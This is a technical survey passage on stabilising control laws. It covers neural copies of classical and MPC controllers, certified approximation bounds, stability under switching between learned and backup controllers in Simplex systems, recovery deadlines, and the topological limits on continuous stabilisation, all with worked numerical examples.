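| u = −1.5x | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| u = −3x | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| u = −11x | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
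| u = −2 sgn(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |

On this plant, a steeper law keeps the state closer to the target but passes more sensor noise to the actuator. The sign law is the extreme case, and its command chatters between −2 and +2. Even with perfect sensors, the sign law makes the state swing up to 0.21 to either side of zero if a computer updates the command every 0.1 s. With the same update period, u = −3x shrinks the state smoothly by about a fifth in each period, but a linear law with a gain above 20 would make the state diverge.

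### Copying a classical law

The universal approximation theorem, which Detailleur and colleagues cite, guarantees that some network can copy a continuous law as closely as the designer chooses on a closed, bounded set of states. It does not specify how large the network must be or guarantee that training will find it. The designer also has to show that the plant stays in the set where the copy is accurate, which the command-error inequality can do if V falls everywhere on the edge of that set.

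If the control law jumps, a continuous network can't copy it with arbitrarily small error. For example, −2 sgn(x) jumps from +2 to −2 at zero, so any continuous copy has a worst-case error of at least 2. Such a copy may still work well. The continuous law u = −2 tanh(100x) is off by almost 2 near zero, yet it stabilises the same plant from the same starting states. So a small copying error is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

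An accurate copy of a continuous control law can also fail to bring the plant exactly to its target. Sontag considers the plant dx/dt = x + u³ with target x = 0. The continuous law u = −∛(2x) turns it into dx/dt = −x, but this law is infinitely steep at zero. A network with Lipschitz constant L and zero output at x = 0 satisfies |u³| ≤ L³|x|³, which is smaller than |x| close to the target, so the plant drifts away from it. However, a network that copies the law to within 0.05 still keeps the state within 0.008 of the target. Engineers call this practical stability, meaning that the plant reaches a small region around the target and stays there but does not necessarily converge to the target.

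In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first train a network to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a linear law that minimises a quadratic cost, because training from random weights often fails to converge. They then train the network together with a neural Lyapunov function, and use an optimisation program to check that the function decreases along the system's trajectories throughout a region. The final network may differ considerably from the regulator, because the proof applies to the network itself.

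The method was tested on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, each with only two state variables. For the pendulum, the best type of neural Lyapunov function certified a region about 2.5 times as large on average as a quadratic function did. For the vehicle, the same type certified a region less than half as large as the quadratic function's. The check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the Lyapunov function's decrease is too slight to verify numerically, so it can support practical stability at best.

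### Why predictive control can lose all robustness

Copying is most useful when the classical law is slow to compute. The main example is model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, an MPC controller uses the plant model to search for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function over a fixed number of future steps, subject to constraints on the states and commands. It applies the first command and repeats the search at the next step. This defines a control law u = κ(x), which usually has no explicit formula.

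A model predictive control law can jump because the optimal plan can change abruptly from one state to the next. For example, passing an obstacle on the left or the right may be equally good at one state, while a small change in the state makes one option better. A constraint can also rule out a plan that is available at a neighbouring state. *Examples When Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Is Nonrobust* (Grimm, Messina, Tuna and Teel, 2004) gives examples of how the controller can lose robustness as a result.

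A plant with two state variables and a command u between 0 and 1 shows what can happen. Its next state is

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u), x₂⁺ = u|x|,

where |x| is the distance of the current state from the target (0, 0). The controller plans two steps ahead, minimises the sum of the squared distances at the current and next states, and requires the plan to end exactly at the target. If x₁ is not zero, the only possible plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0. The first command sets x₁ to zero and moves the whole distance into x₂, and the second sets x₂ to zero. If x₁ is already zero, the cheapest plan starts with u = 0 and reaches the target in one step. The law is therefore u = 1 everywhere except on the line x₁ = 0, where it is u = 0.

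From (1, 1), the plant moves to (0, 1.41) and then to the target. If a disturbance adds one millionth to x₁ at every step, the plant instead arrives at (0.000001, 1.41), just off the line. The controller commands u = 1 again, and the plant stays about 1.41 from the target. A smaller disturbance has the same effect, so the controller has no robustness.

Neither of Sontag's arguments applies here, because the control law and the usual Lyapunov function for MPC both jump. The law jumps by 1 at the line. The Lyapunov function, which is the optimal value of the MPC objective, is 2 at (0, 1.41) and 4 right next to it, so the tiny disturbance undoes all the progress of the previous step. The plant itself is easy to control. The constant command u = 0.5 reduces the distance to the target by at least 29% per step, so a disturbance of at most w per step eventually leaves the plant within 3.5w of the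 target. The requirement to end exactly at the target within two steps rules out this slower approach.

An accurate copy of a controller can be robust only if the original is robust. In the example, a network that always outputs 1 matches the MPC law everywhere except on a line, which has zero area, but it never brings the plant to the target, even without disturbances.

### A certified copy of a robust design

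Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, start from an MPC design that tolerates a disturbance of known size, and treat the copying error as part of that disturbance. Each plan has to end in a region around the target rather than at a single point, and this region lies inside a larger one. A simple terminal law can bring the plant from anywhere in the larger region to the smaller one in one step. If a disturbance pushes the end of the old plan out of the smaller region but not out of the larger one, the controller can repair the plan by adding one step of the terminal law. In the example with two state variables, a target region of radius 0.1 would let the controller choose u = 0 at (0.000001, 1.41), which sets x₂ to zero at once.

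The design also tightens the constraints on each predicted state by the distance that errors could have moved the plant by then. Let L_x and L_u be the Lipschitz constants of the next state with respect to the current state and the command. A command error of at most ε moves the next state by at most L_uε, and after n steps the margin has grown to

L_uε(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1).

When L_x > 1, the margin grows exponentially with the number of steps, like the Grönwall bound for backup trajectories. In a model of a drone's vertical motion with L_x = 1.05, the margin after 29 steps removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. A longer horizon therefore lets the controller plan further ahead, but within a smaller range of states.

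With these margins, and a small enough disturbance, the search has a solution at every step if it has one at the start, and the closed loop is input-to-state stable. The remaining task is to prove that the network's error never exceeds ε. Alsmeier and colleagues do this by comparing each state x with a nearby training state x*. Going from κ(x) to the network's command n(x) takes three steps:

1. From κ(x) to κ(x*), the MPC law changes by at most L_MPC|x − x*|.
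2. From κ(x*) to n(x*), the difference is at most ε_D, the largest error on the training data.
3. From n(x*) to n(x), the network changes by at most L_NN|x − x*|.

The total is at most ε if the training state lies within

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN)

of x. It must also lie in the same neighbourhood of x on which the MPC law is Lipschitz. Continuity is what extends the error bound from a finite number of training states to all the states between them.

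Alsmeier and colleagues applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. The command is a feed concentration between 1 and 1.5 mol/L, and they allowed an error of ε = 0.05, a tenth of that range. With ε_D = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, every state needs a training state within about 0.006. Meeting this requirement took 6,417,883 training examples. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

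They then ran both controllers from 100 starting states for 160 steps each. The network's error never exceeded 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the allowed value, and neither controller violated a constraint. The network reduced the mean computation time from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds, a factor of about 35.

The simulations support the method, but the reactor's certificate relies on an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the network's Lipschitz bound during training, but they estimated the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law from finite differences at 10,000 states. If the law is steeper somewhere between those states, the true error could exceed the certified error bound. The number of training states also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving δ multiplies the number of training states by about 16 with four state variables and by about 4,000 with twelve.

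A second theorem allows the MPC law to be irregular on a set of states with zero volume. If random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the plant, then with probability one the state never lands on this set and the guarantees hold. This helps with kinks, where the active constraints change but the command does not jump. It doesn't help with jumps larger than 2ε, because a continuous network can't be within ε of the law on both sides. For the reactor, this limits any jump to 0.1 mol/L.

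The optimiser behind an MPC law also introduces errors, because it stops before it finds the exact optimum. In *Practical sample-and-hold stabilization of nonlinear systems under approximate optimizers*, Osinenko, Beckenbach and Streif (2018) study such errors for a different family of optimisation-based laws, which may be discontinuous. They prove practical stability if the computer updates the command often enough and the optimiser is accurate enough at each update. Their proof needs a condition on how uniformly the control-Lyapunov function changes in each direction, because even a slightly inexact optimum can lose the property that makes the function decrease.

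## Does stability survive repeated switching between controllers?

With bounded correction or imitation, a single Lyapunov function covers the whole closed loop. A Simplex system switches between different control laws, and there may be no single function that decreases under all of them. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, note that switching can make a system diverge even if it is exponentially stable under each law. Careful switching can also stabilise a system that is unstable under every law. Convergence therefore depends on the switching rule as well as the laws.

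### Two stable laws that are unstable together

TalTech's *Lecture6 Stability of Hybrid Systems* gives an example with two closed loops, A₁ and A₂:

- A₁: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −100x₁ − x₂
- A₂: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂, dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − x₂

Both are linear and therefore Lipschitz continuous, and under either one the state spirals clockwise into the target (0, 0). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, A₁ moves the state around ellipses about three times as tall as wide, while A₂ moves it around ellipses about three times as wide as tall. A full turn takes 0.2 s, and the ellipses shrink by 63% every second.

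Suppose A₁ is active where x₁x₂ is negative and A₂ where it is positive. From (1, 0), A₁ takes the state along a quarter of a tall ellipse to (0, −3.01) in about 0.05 s. A₂ then takes it along a quarter of a wide ellipse to (−9.05, 0). The distance from the target triples every quarter turn, so after one second it is about four billion times its starting value. The inward spiral shrinks the state by only 5% per quarter turn, far too little to offset the stretch from each ellipse's short axis to its long one.

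If the two regions are swapped, the distance falls to a third of its previous value every quarter turn, and the system converges much faster than under either law alone.

The switched law jumps at the axes, but smoothing the jump does not solve the problem. Suppose a blended controller gives A₂ the weight ½ + x₁x₂/|x|² and A₁ the rest. The weight changes gradually between 0 and 1 as the state turns, and the combined law is Lipschitz. If r is the distance from the target and θ the angle of the state, then

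dr/dt = (45 sin²(2θ) − 1) r.

The state nearly doubles every quarter turn, about every 0.03 s. Lipschitz continuity ensures that this system has exactly one trajectory from each state, but that trajectory diverges.

### How long each law has to stay in charge

One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time for which each law must stay in charge before another may take over. For this example, take the Lyapunov functions V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² for A₁ and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² for A₂. When V₁ is differentiated along A₁, the cross terms cancel and leave

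dV₁/dt = −20x₁² − 2x₂² = −2V₁.

In the same way, dV₂/dt = −2V₂ along A₂. Each function therefore shrinks by a factor of e^(−2T) if its law stays in charge for T seconds. At a switch, the proof has to change from one function to the other. Neither is ever more than 10 times the other, so the change costs at most a factor of 10. The system converges if the shrinking outweighs this cost:

10e^(−2T) < 1, or T > ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 s.

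This dwell-time condition is almost exact here, although such conditions can be stricter than necessary because they assume the worst case at every switch. If each law is active for 23 quarter turns (1.14 s) and the switches happen on the axes, the state still grows by 0.9% per switch.

In general, if every Lyapunov function falls at a rate of at least λ and a switch multiplies the value by at most μ, the dwell time has to exceed ln(μ)/λ. Lin and Antsaklis explain that some switches may come sooner, as long as the average interval is long enough. They allow at most N₀ + t/τ switches in the first t seconds, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for an occasional burst. In the example, a burst of three extra switches could increase V by a factor of 1,000 and the state by a factor of about 32. The state would still converge, but it might leave the safe set first.

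No dwell time is necessary if a single Lyapunov function decreases under every control law, because switching then never increases it. For linear systems, Lin and Antsaklis report that such a common function exists whenever the system is asymptotically stable under every possible switching pattern, though it need not be quadratic. Since A₁ and A₂ are not asymptotically stable under every switching pattern, they have no common Lyapunov function, quadratic or otherwise.

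Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives a condition based on the state instead of on timing. Whenever a law takes over again, its Lyapunov function must be lower than when that law last gave up control. Trajectories that start near the target then stay near it, but they may not converge. The example violates this condition because V₁ is about 9 when A₁ hands over and 820 when A₁ takes over again one quarter turn later. The result assumes that each law gives Lipschitz dynamics and that only finitely many switches happen in a finite time, but it doesn't require the command to be continuous at a switch.

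### When one of the laws is unproved

Dwell-time proofs of this kind need every law to be stable, and nobody has proved that for the learned controller. If a law is unstable, the time it stays active needs an upper limit. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems* (2021) calls this limit the flee time and calculates how long the stable law must then stay active to compensate. *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) derives similar conditions as formal proof rules in a logic for such systems.

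Suppose a single function V falls at a rate of 2 per second under the backup and grows at a rate of at most 3 per second under the learned controller. If the learned controller runs for one second, the backup then has to run for more than 1.5 seconds to guarantee that V is lower than it was at the start.

The growth rate is hard to justify for a neural network. If the network outputs even a slightly wrong command at the target, it pushes the state away from V = 0, and no finite rate can describe growth from zero. The plant can then at best stay near the target, as in the practical stability results for imperfect copies, and it may not stay very near if the network's errors are large.

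### Why invariance survives

Suppose two control laws each keep the same set invariant. The plant follows only one of them between switches, so a trajectory that starts in the set is still in it at the next switch. The other law then takes over and also keeps the trajectory in the set. If there are finitely many switches in any finite time, the plant stays in the set under any switching pattern, without a minimum dwell time.

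Both control laws must keep the same set invariant. The region V₁ ≤ c is invariant under A₁, but A₂ takes the state out of it, and the only bounded set invariant under both is the target itself. A Simplex monitor avoids this problem by checking every learned command against the backup controller's recoverable set.

A hybrid controller can therefore be provably safe and still never settle. Suppose a cart with dynamics dx/dt = u must stay within 1 m of the origin. The learned law u = 0.5 − x drives the cart toward a mark at 0.5 m, and the backup law u = −0.5 − x drives it toward a waiting position at −0.5 m. Both laws keep the cart within its limits, so every switching pattern is safe. But if the laws alternate every second, the cart ends up swinging between −0.23 m and 0.23 m forever.

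A longer dwell time makes this worse. If the laws alternate every five seconds, the cart swings between −0.49 m and 0.49 m, because it has time to get closer to each target. Dwell time restored convergence for A₁ and A₂ because they share a target. For laws with different targets, *Dwell time for switched systems with multiple equilibria on a finite time-interval* (2017) proves only that a suitable dwell time keeps the state within a chosen neighbourhood of a limiting set.

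### Switching between several backup controllers

Jäger and colleagues use more than one backup, so their system switches during a recovery as well as before and after it. The plant is a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path, and its state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The backups are versions of a simple law that steers towards a point further along the path. Jäger and colleagues selected two from 24 versions, a slow one with a desired speed of 1 m/s and a fast one with 1.5 m/s. The fast backup's certified region is about 12% smaller than the slow one's.

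They certify each backup in two stages:

1. They find an ellipse of states around the path in which the closed loop contracts for every permitted path curvature.
2. They divide the state space into cells, and use reachability analysis to test whether every trajectory from a cell stays within the 1 m limit and enters the ellipse within 3.5 s. If a cell fails, the program splits it and tries again.

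The second stage runs separately for each narrow range of curvatures and records the longest time a recovery into the ellipse can take. Jäger and colleagues call this the maximum dwell time, though it is not a minimum time between switches. It determines how far ahead the monitor needs data on the path's curvature. The monitor then uses only the states certified for all the curvatures on that stretch. Certifying one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

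The learned controller keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor may hand over only to a backup with a shorter maximum recovery time. Because the number of backups is finite, these switches must end, so the backups cannot keep alternating as A₁ and A₂ do. Adhikary and Dey also choose between several backups according to the state, but theirs differ in sampling period, which lets the system limit its use of computing resources.

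Jäger and colleagues first simulated the equations used for certification. They ran each setup 1,000 times, reversing the steering for three seconds in every run. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path, although the monitor's lookahead was only one control period (0.05 s). The learned controller had slightly more freedom with both backups available, since the monitor intervened at 0.44 m from the path on average, compared with 0.41 m for the slow backup alone and 0.39 m for the fast one.

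One period was not enough for the real robot, whose wheels slip and motors respond with a delay. The table shows the largest deviation from circular paths of three curvatures, again with deliberate faults.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Slow backup | Fast backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
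| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

A more realistic simulation had suggested that 0.5 s would be enough. On the robot, each backup alone stayed within the limit at that setting, but the combination broke it in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to direct switches to the fast backup during a recovery. In theory such a switch is safe, because the robot is in the fast backup's certified region, but the model behind that region leaves out wheel slip and motor delay. The numbers are too small to show that two backups are generally riskier than one.

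The last test used a neural network trained to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. With the monitor looking 0.6 s ahead, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and strayed at most 0.41 m from the path. The backups intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, not counting interventions at the start and end of the route. This was a less severe test of the monitor than the deliberate faults, because there were only three runs and the network seldom failed. The safety margin in all the hardware tests also came from trial and error, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

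Over 81,749 decisions on the circular paths, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control period. The worst case is a measurement rather than a proven limit, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

### When control should return

In a Simplex system, the choice of when to return control to the learned controller doesn't affect the safety proof, because the monitor still checks every learned command. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) therefore uses a rule of thumb to prevent frequent switching. Control returns when the barrier function h is large enough to stay nonnegative for a chosen number of periods at its current rate of change. For example, if h is changing at 2 m/s and the designer chooses ten periods of 0.1 s, h must be at least 2 m. Phan and colleagues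 designed their return rules for a neural controller with the same goal.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a timer instead, and returns control to the learned controller once the backup has run for the dwell time. This is easy to implement, but a fixed time can be too long after a small error and too short after a large one. The timer also doesn't guarantee that the system converges, because the dwell-time theorem applies only if the learned controller is stable too.

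Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller when the state enters the ellipse, or a slightly smaller one to avoid switching back and forth. They argue that dwell times are then unnecessary because the ellipse's quadratic function is a common Lyapunov function. The argument is convincing for changes of path curvature under one backup controller, since they checked the function for every permitted curvature. It does not extend to the learned controller, under which the function may rise. Their method therefore establishes only that each intervention brings the robot back to the ellipse, as far as the model is accurate.

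Convergence is much easier to prove when the switch is permanent. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) prove it for a single switch to a recovery law that contracts towards a reference trajectory. If the switch happens inside a certified tube of radius r around the reference, the distance to the reference, in a suitable metric, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), where γ is the contraction rate. Contraction also keeps the plant in the tube if the disturbance is at most γr.

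This proof makes assumptions about the learned controller only before the switch, when the monitor has to determine how long the plant will remain in the tube. One of the monitor's checks uses a limit on how fast the rate of approach to the edge can change, which assumes that the closed loop is smooth under the learned controller. A network whose commands jump would violate that assumption. The plant also converges to the recovery reference, which may be unrelated to the task.

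### Permanent switches and recovery deadlines

A permanent switch can also stop a learned controller that was about to succeed. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, describes this problem in a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller infers actuator faults during flight and adapts to them. Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. However, the spacecraft may behave badly until the controller has identified the fault. If a safety shield responds by latching into a safe hold, taking control without giving it back, the learned controller cannot finish its recovery.

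Shojaei's alternative gives the controller a deadline to recover. The shield accounts for the ongoing adaptation when deciding whether to engage, but still engages if the controller fails to recover. With this rule, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous. That figure measures how much control the shield left to the controller, not the probability that the spacecraft is safe.

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a separate set of calibration runs. Suppose engineers record the recovery times in 2,000 successful runs and want a deadline that at least 95% of future successful recoveries will meet. The standard rule sets the deadline at the 1,901st shortest time. This works for any distribution of recovery times, as long as the future runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

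The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set could give a deadline that is too short. A lemma in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a stricter rule to guard against this. Under that rule, engineers would have to set the deadline at the 1,968th shortest time to be 99% confident that it covers 95% of successful recoveries. With fewer than 922 runs, the rule gives no deadline.

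Neither rule covers a change in the distribution. A retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered in only 57–67% of cases when faults were outside the original training range, and a deadline calibrated on milder faults would carry no guarantee for those faults. Changing the controller can also change the distribution. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* accounts for this by adding a margin for how much a new control policy can alter the errors, but this requires a bound on that change.

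Even when the distribution stays the same, the certificate limits only how often the shield cuts off a recovery that would have succeeded. At 5% per recovery, the chance of at least one such interruption in 20 independent recoveries is 64%. The certificate also doesn't prove that waiting is safe, since a spacecraft could leave the recoverable set before the deadline and the backup would then take over too late. Shojaei's shield includes nine logical safety rules, and a model checker has verified that its predictions for them are sound. A deadline needs the same kind of check to show that the state stays recoverable while the shield waits.

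## What happens when no continuous controller can do the task?

In a Simplex system, the command jumps because the designers chose to switch controllers. For some tasks a jump is unavoidable, because no continuous law u = k(x) can bring the plant to its target from every permitted starting state. This limit also applies to the backup controller, which the backup-set theorem assumes is Lipschitz and therefore continuous.

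### An obstacle in the way

Sontag illustrates the problem with a dog trying to reach a cat on the other side of a rectangular obstacle. The dog can pass the obstacle on the left or on the right. Any control law must either send the dog opposite ways from some neighbouring positions or fail to bring it to the cat from at least one position.

Suppose a Lipschitz law brought the dog to the cat from every starting point, and a ring of dogs around the obstacle all followed it. Neighbouring dogs would move similarly, so the ring could stretch and bend but not break. After enough time, every dog would be within a metre of the cat, and the ring would no longer surround the obstacle. But an unbroken ring can't come off the obstacle unless some dog passes through the obstacle, so no such law exists.

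The mathematician John Milnor proved that the region of attraction of an asymptotically stable target must be diffeomorphic to Euclidean space, meaning one could stretch it smoothly, without tearing or gluing, into a whole line, plane or higher-dimensional space. A plane with a hole in it cannot be stretched this way.

Whether a continuous controller can do the task depends more on the shape of the permitted region than on the number of forbidden zones. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) considers states on a sphere, such as the directions in which a camera can point. If there is one forbidden zone, the rest of the sphere can be flattened into a plane, and a continuous law can reach the target from every permitted direction. This is impossible with two forbidden zones or with none, because the permitted region then doesn't have the shape of a plane.

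### Obstacles hidden in the equations of motion

A plant can have the same problem in an empty room. Sontag's example is a shopping cart whose wheels do not slip sideways. Its state is its position (x₁, x₂) and its heading θ, and its two inputs are the driving speed u₁ and the turning rate u₂:

dx₁/dt = u₁ cos θ, dx₂/dt = u₁ sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂.

The cart can reach any position and heading, but it can't move directly sideways. If it is one metre to the side of its target and already has the right heading, it first has to turn left or right.

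The control theorist Roger Brockett found a test for such cases. If a continuous law stabilises the target, then states and commands close to zero must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity vector. The cart fails this test because it cannot produce the velocity (0, ε, 0), a slow sideways drift with no turning. The first component requires u₁ cos θ = 0. For headings within 90 degrees of the target heading, cos θ is positive, so u₁ = 0. The second component is then 0 instead of ε.

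Brockett's original proof uses a Lyapunov function V for the closed loop dx/dt = F(x), and has three steps:

1. On the edge of a region V ≤ c, the velocity F points strictly inward.
2. Subtract a small constant vector p from the velocity everywhere. The new velocity F − p still points inward on the edge, so the region is invariant under it.
3. By a fixed-point theorem, a continuous motion that keeps such a region invariant has a resting point inside it. There F(x) − p = 0, so the original closed loop produces the velocity p at that state.

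Sontag notes that the test rules out a continuous controller for every plant that stands still without commands and has fewer inputs than state variables, provided that its inputs act in independent directions at the target. Parking most wheeled vehicles is one such case. The delivery robot in the previous section avoids the problem because its backup only has to reduce sideways distance and heading error while the robot drives along a path, not park it.

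A plant can pass the test and still have no continuous stabilising law. Sontag obtains such a plant by restricting how the cart moves. The cart first turns until it is tangent to a circle that touches the x₁-axis at the target, then drives only along that circle, forwards or backwards. On a circle above the axis (those below are mirror images), the target is the lowest point. If the cart always went clockwise, it would have to go all the way round whenever it started slightly past the target, which violates stability. The law therefore has to command clockwise motion just to the right of the target and counterclockwise motion just to the left. A continuous law must then command zero somewhere on the rest of the circle, and the cart stops there instead of reaching the target.

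### How small sensor errors can trap the state

The obvious discontinuous law sends the cart clockwise on the right half of the circle and counterclockwise on the left half, so the command jumps at the top. Suppose the cart moves at 1 m/s, a computer updates the command every 0.01 s, and the position sensor can be wrong by up to 5 cm. If the cart is 1 cm to the left of the top but the sensor places it on the right, the law commands clockwise motion, which takes the cart back to the top. If the sensor then places it on the left, the cart turns back again. As long as the errors keep putting the cart on the wrong side, it stays near the top.

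This is a worst case, because only errors that depend on which side the cart is on can trap it for long. A constant sensor error just moves the decision point, and independent random errors would free the cart within about a quarter of a second on average. But a guarantee that covers every error up to 5 cm must also cover the errors that trap the cart.

The law −2 sgn(x) from an earlier section also jumps, yet it tolerates sensor errors because its jump is at the target and the commands on both sides push the state towards the target. At the top of the circle, the commands push the state away from the jump, and a sensor error reverses them, pushing the state back towards it.

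Ledyaev and Sontag showed that a plant has a control law k that withstands small errors if and only if it has a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function V. With a sensor error e and an actuator error d, the plant in state x receives k(x + e) + d instead of k(x). To withstand these errors, the law must bring the state from any starting distance K to within any chosen distance ε of the target, whenever the errors are below some limit and the computer updates the command often enough. The limit may depend on K and ε, but it must not shrink as the updates become more frequent.

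The circle plant has no such function. On any circle, V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so its maximum is away from the target. If V is differentiable there, its slope along the circle is zero, and no command reduces V because the cart can only move along the circle. Sontag's control-Lyapunov function for this plant has a crease along the x₂-axis, where the law jumps.

For plants in which the command enters linearly, the theorem implies that if any discontinuous law is robust to small errors, then there is also a robust law that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. So when a task requires a discontinuity somewhere other than the target, no law that depends only on the current measurement is robust to small errors.

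Sontag reports that even a discontinuous law can stabilise a plant for all Filippov trajectories only if the plant passes Brockett's test. At the top of the circle, for example, Filippov's construction averages the two directions, which allows the cart to stand still. Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin instead define trajectories by sampling, where the computer measures the state and holds the command until the next measurement. Under this definition, a plant has a stabilising feedback law if, from every state, some command signal can steer it to the target without large detours. That law may be as sensitive to errors as the law on the circle.

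### What a continuous law does near an obstacle

Many robot designers use a continuous control law anyway and accept that it fails from some starting points. The classic design is the potential field, an artificial landscape with a valley at the target and hills at the obstacles. The robot moves downhill and can get stuck in a second valley, for instance behind an obstacle.

Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, construct landscapes without such valleys for regions whose outer edge and obstacles are all spheres, and for any region that can be smoothly deformed into one of these. The target is the only minimum, and every other resting point is a saddle, like a mountain pass. The starting points that lead to saddles form a set of zero volume. The designer has to raise a parameter in the formula above an unknown threshold, and Berkane, Bisoffi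 and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, consider this tuning the method's main drawback.

Safety filters can create resting points that are worse than saddles because all nearby trajectories converge to them. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study a common quadratic program that combines a barrier inequality with a Lyapunov condition. The program must satisfy the barrier inequality but can relax the Lyapunov condition for a penalty, since otherwise it might have no solution. If the only way to reduce the Lyapunov function V leads into the obstacle, the optimal command is zero and the robot stops at the obstacle's edge.

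In one of their examples, the robot's velocity is the command, the target is (0, 0), and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 around (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²). At (0, 4.5), directly behind the obstacle, the robot stops. Whether it stays there depends on how V changes along the edge. If the robot moves round the edge by a small angle φ (in radians), V changes by about

(1.125w − 3.375)φ²,

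where w is the weight of x₁² inside the bracket. With w = 6, V rises by 3.375φ² on either side. The robot therefore returns to the resting point after a small push, and the resting point is asymptotically stable. Reis and colleagues show a simulated robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, and never reaches the target.

With w = 1, V falls by 2.25φ² on either side, and the resting point is a saddle. Suppose the learned controller commands the velocity −x, straight towards the target, and a barrier filter keeps the robot out of the disc. A robot on the edge, only 1 mm to one side of the saddle, then slides more than 50 degrees round the disc in under four seconds. A designer can therefore often avoid the stable trap by choosing V carefully, and the remaining saddle seldom matters in practice. It does matter for a worst-case guarantee because, as Berkane and colleagues point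 out, arbitrarily small adversarial disturbances can keep the state away from the target for some starting points under any continuous law.

Reis and colleagues propose a program that rotates V as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that lowering V no longer means heading straight into it. They prove that no resting points remain on the obstacle's edge, and all trajectories in their simulations reach the target. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible resting points for a wider class of plants and also modifies the program. Neither change can make the robot converge from every start if its motion depends continuously on its starting position. The ring of dogs would still have to pass through the obstacle to close up at the target, even if each dog had its own rotating V.

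The same limit applies to learned controllers, since networks with the usual activation functions are continuous. The output of a network of threshold units, which each output 0 or 1, can jump. Sontag proved in 1992 that such networks can stabilise nonlinear plants in general if they have two hidden layers, but not always if they have one. With two state variables, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line. If the network's output is a weighted sum of these units, a jump has the same size along the whole line. A second layer can confine the jump to part of the line, such as the stretch behind an obstacle. Training may still fail to find a suitable network, because the result only concerns what a network can represent.

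### Holding or storing the decision

The circle law fails because the cart can reverse its decision before it has left the region where the sensor may be wrong. Sontag's first remedy is a minimum holding time:

1. Measure the position and choose a direction.
2. Keep going in that direction for a fixed time T, even if it was the wrong choice.
3. Measure again only when T has passed.

In the worst case, the cart starts 5 cm to the left of the top and the sensor reading puts it on the right. At 1 m/s, the cart takes 0.1 s to reach 5 cm to the right of the top, and beyond that point sensor error can no longer put it on the wrong side. Any holding time above 0.1 s therefore keeps the cart from getting stuck near the top. With T = 0.15 s, however, the cart can overshoot the target, and sensor errors there can add to the overshoot, so it is guaranteed only to end up within 20 cm of the target.

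Sontag gives a general theorem of this kind for the plants that sampling can stabilise. The largest tolerable error is proportional to the shortest time between measurements. The computer has to sample often enough to keep the plant stable, but not so often that the errors can trap it. This is compatible with Ledyaev and Sontag's result, which requires a tolerance that doesn't shrink with faster sampling.

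Hysteresis, the second remedy, allows fast sampling because the controller stores its decision. On the circle, it works as follows:

1. Choose a direction from the first measurement and store it.
2. At each later measurement, keep the stored direction unless the sensor places the cart more than 6 cm beyond the top on the other side.
3. If it does, reverse the stored direction.

Suppose the controller switches from clockwise to counterclockwise when the cart's measured position is more than 6 cm to the left of the top. The sensor error is at most 5 cm, so the cart is at least 1 cm to the left. It then moves further left, so its measured position can never again be more than 4 cm to the right. A second reversal would require a measurement of more than 6 cm to the right, so it can't happen. If the first measurement was wrong, the route may be up to 10 cm longer. In general, the margin must be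 at least as large as the sensor error.

Ledyaev and Sontag's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the command now depends on a stored bit as well as the measurement. Two carts at the same place can go in different directions if their stored bits differ. The ring argument doesn't apply either, since a bit can't change gradually from one dog to the next.

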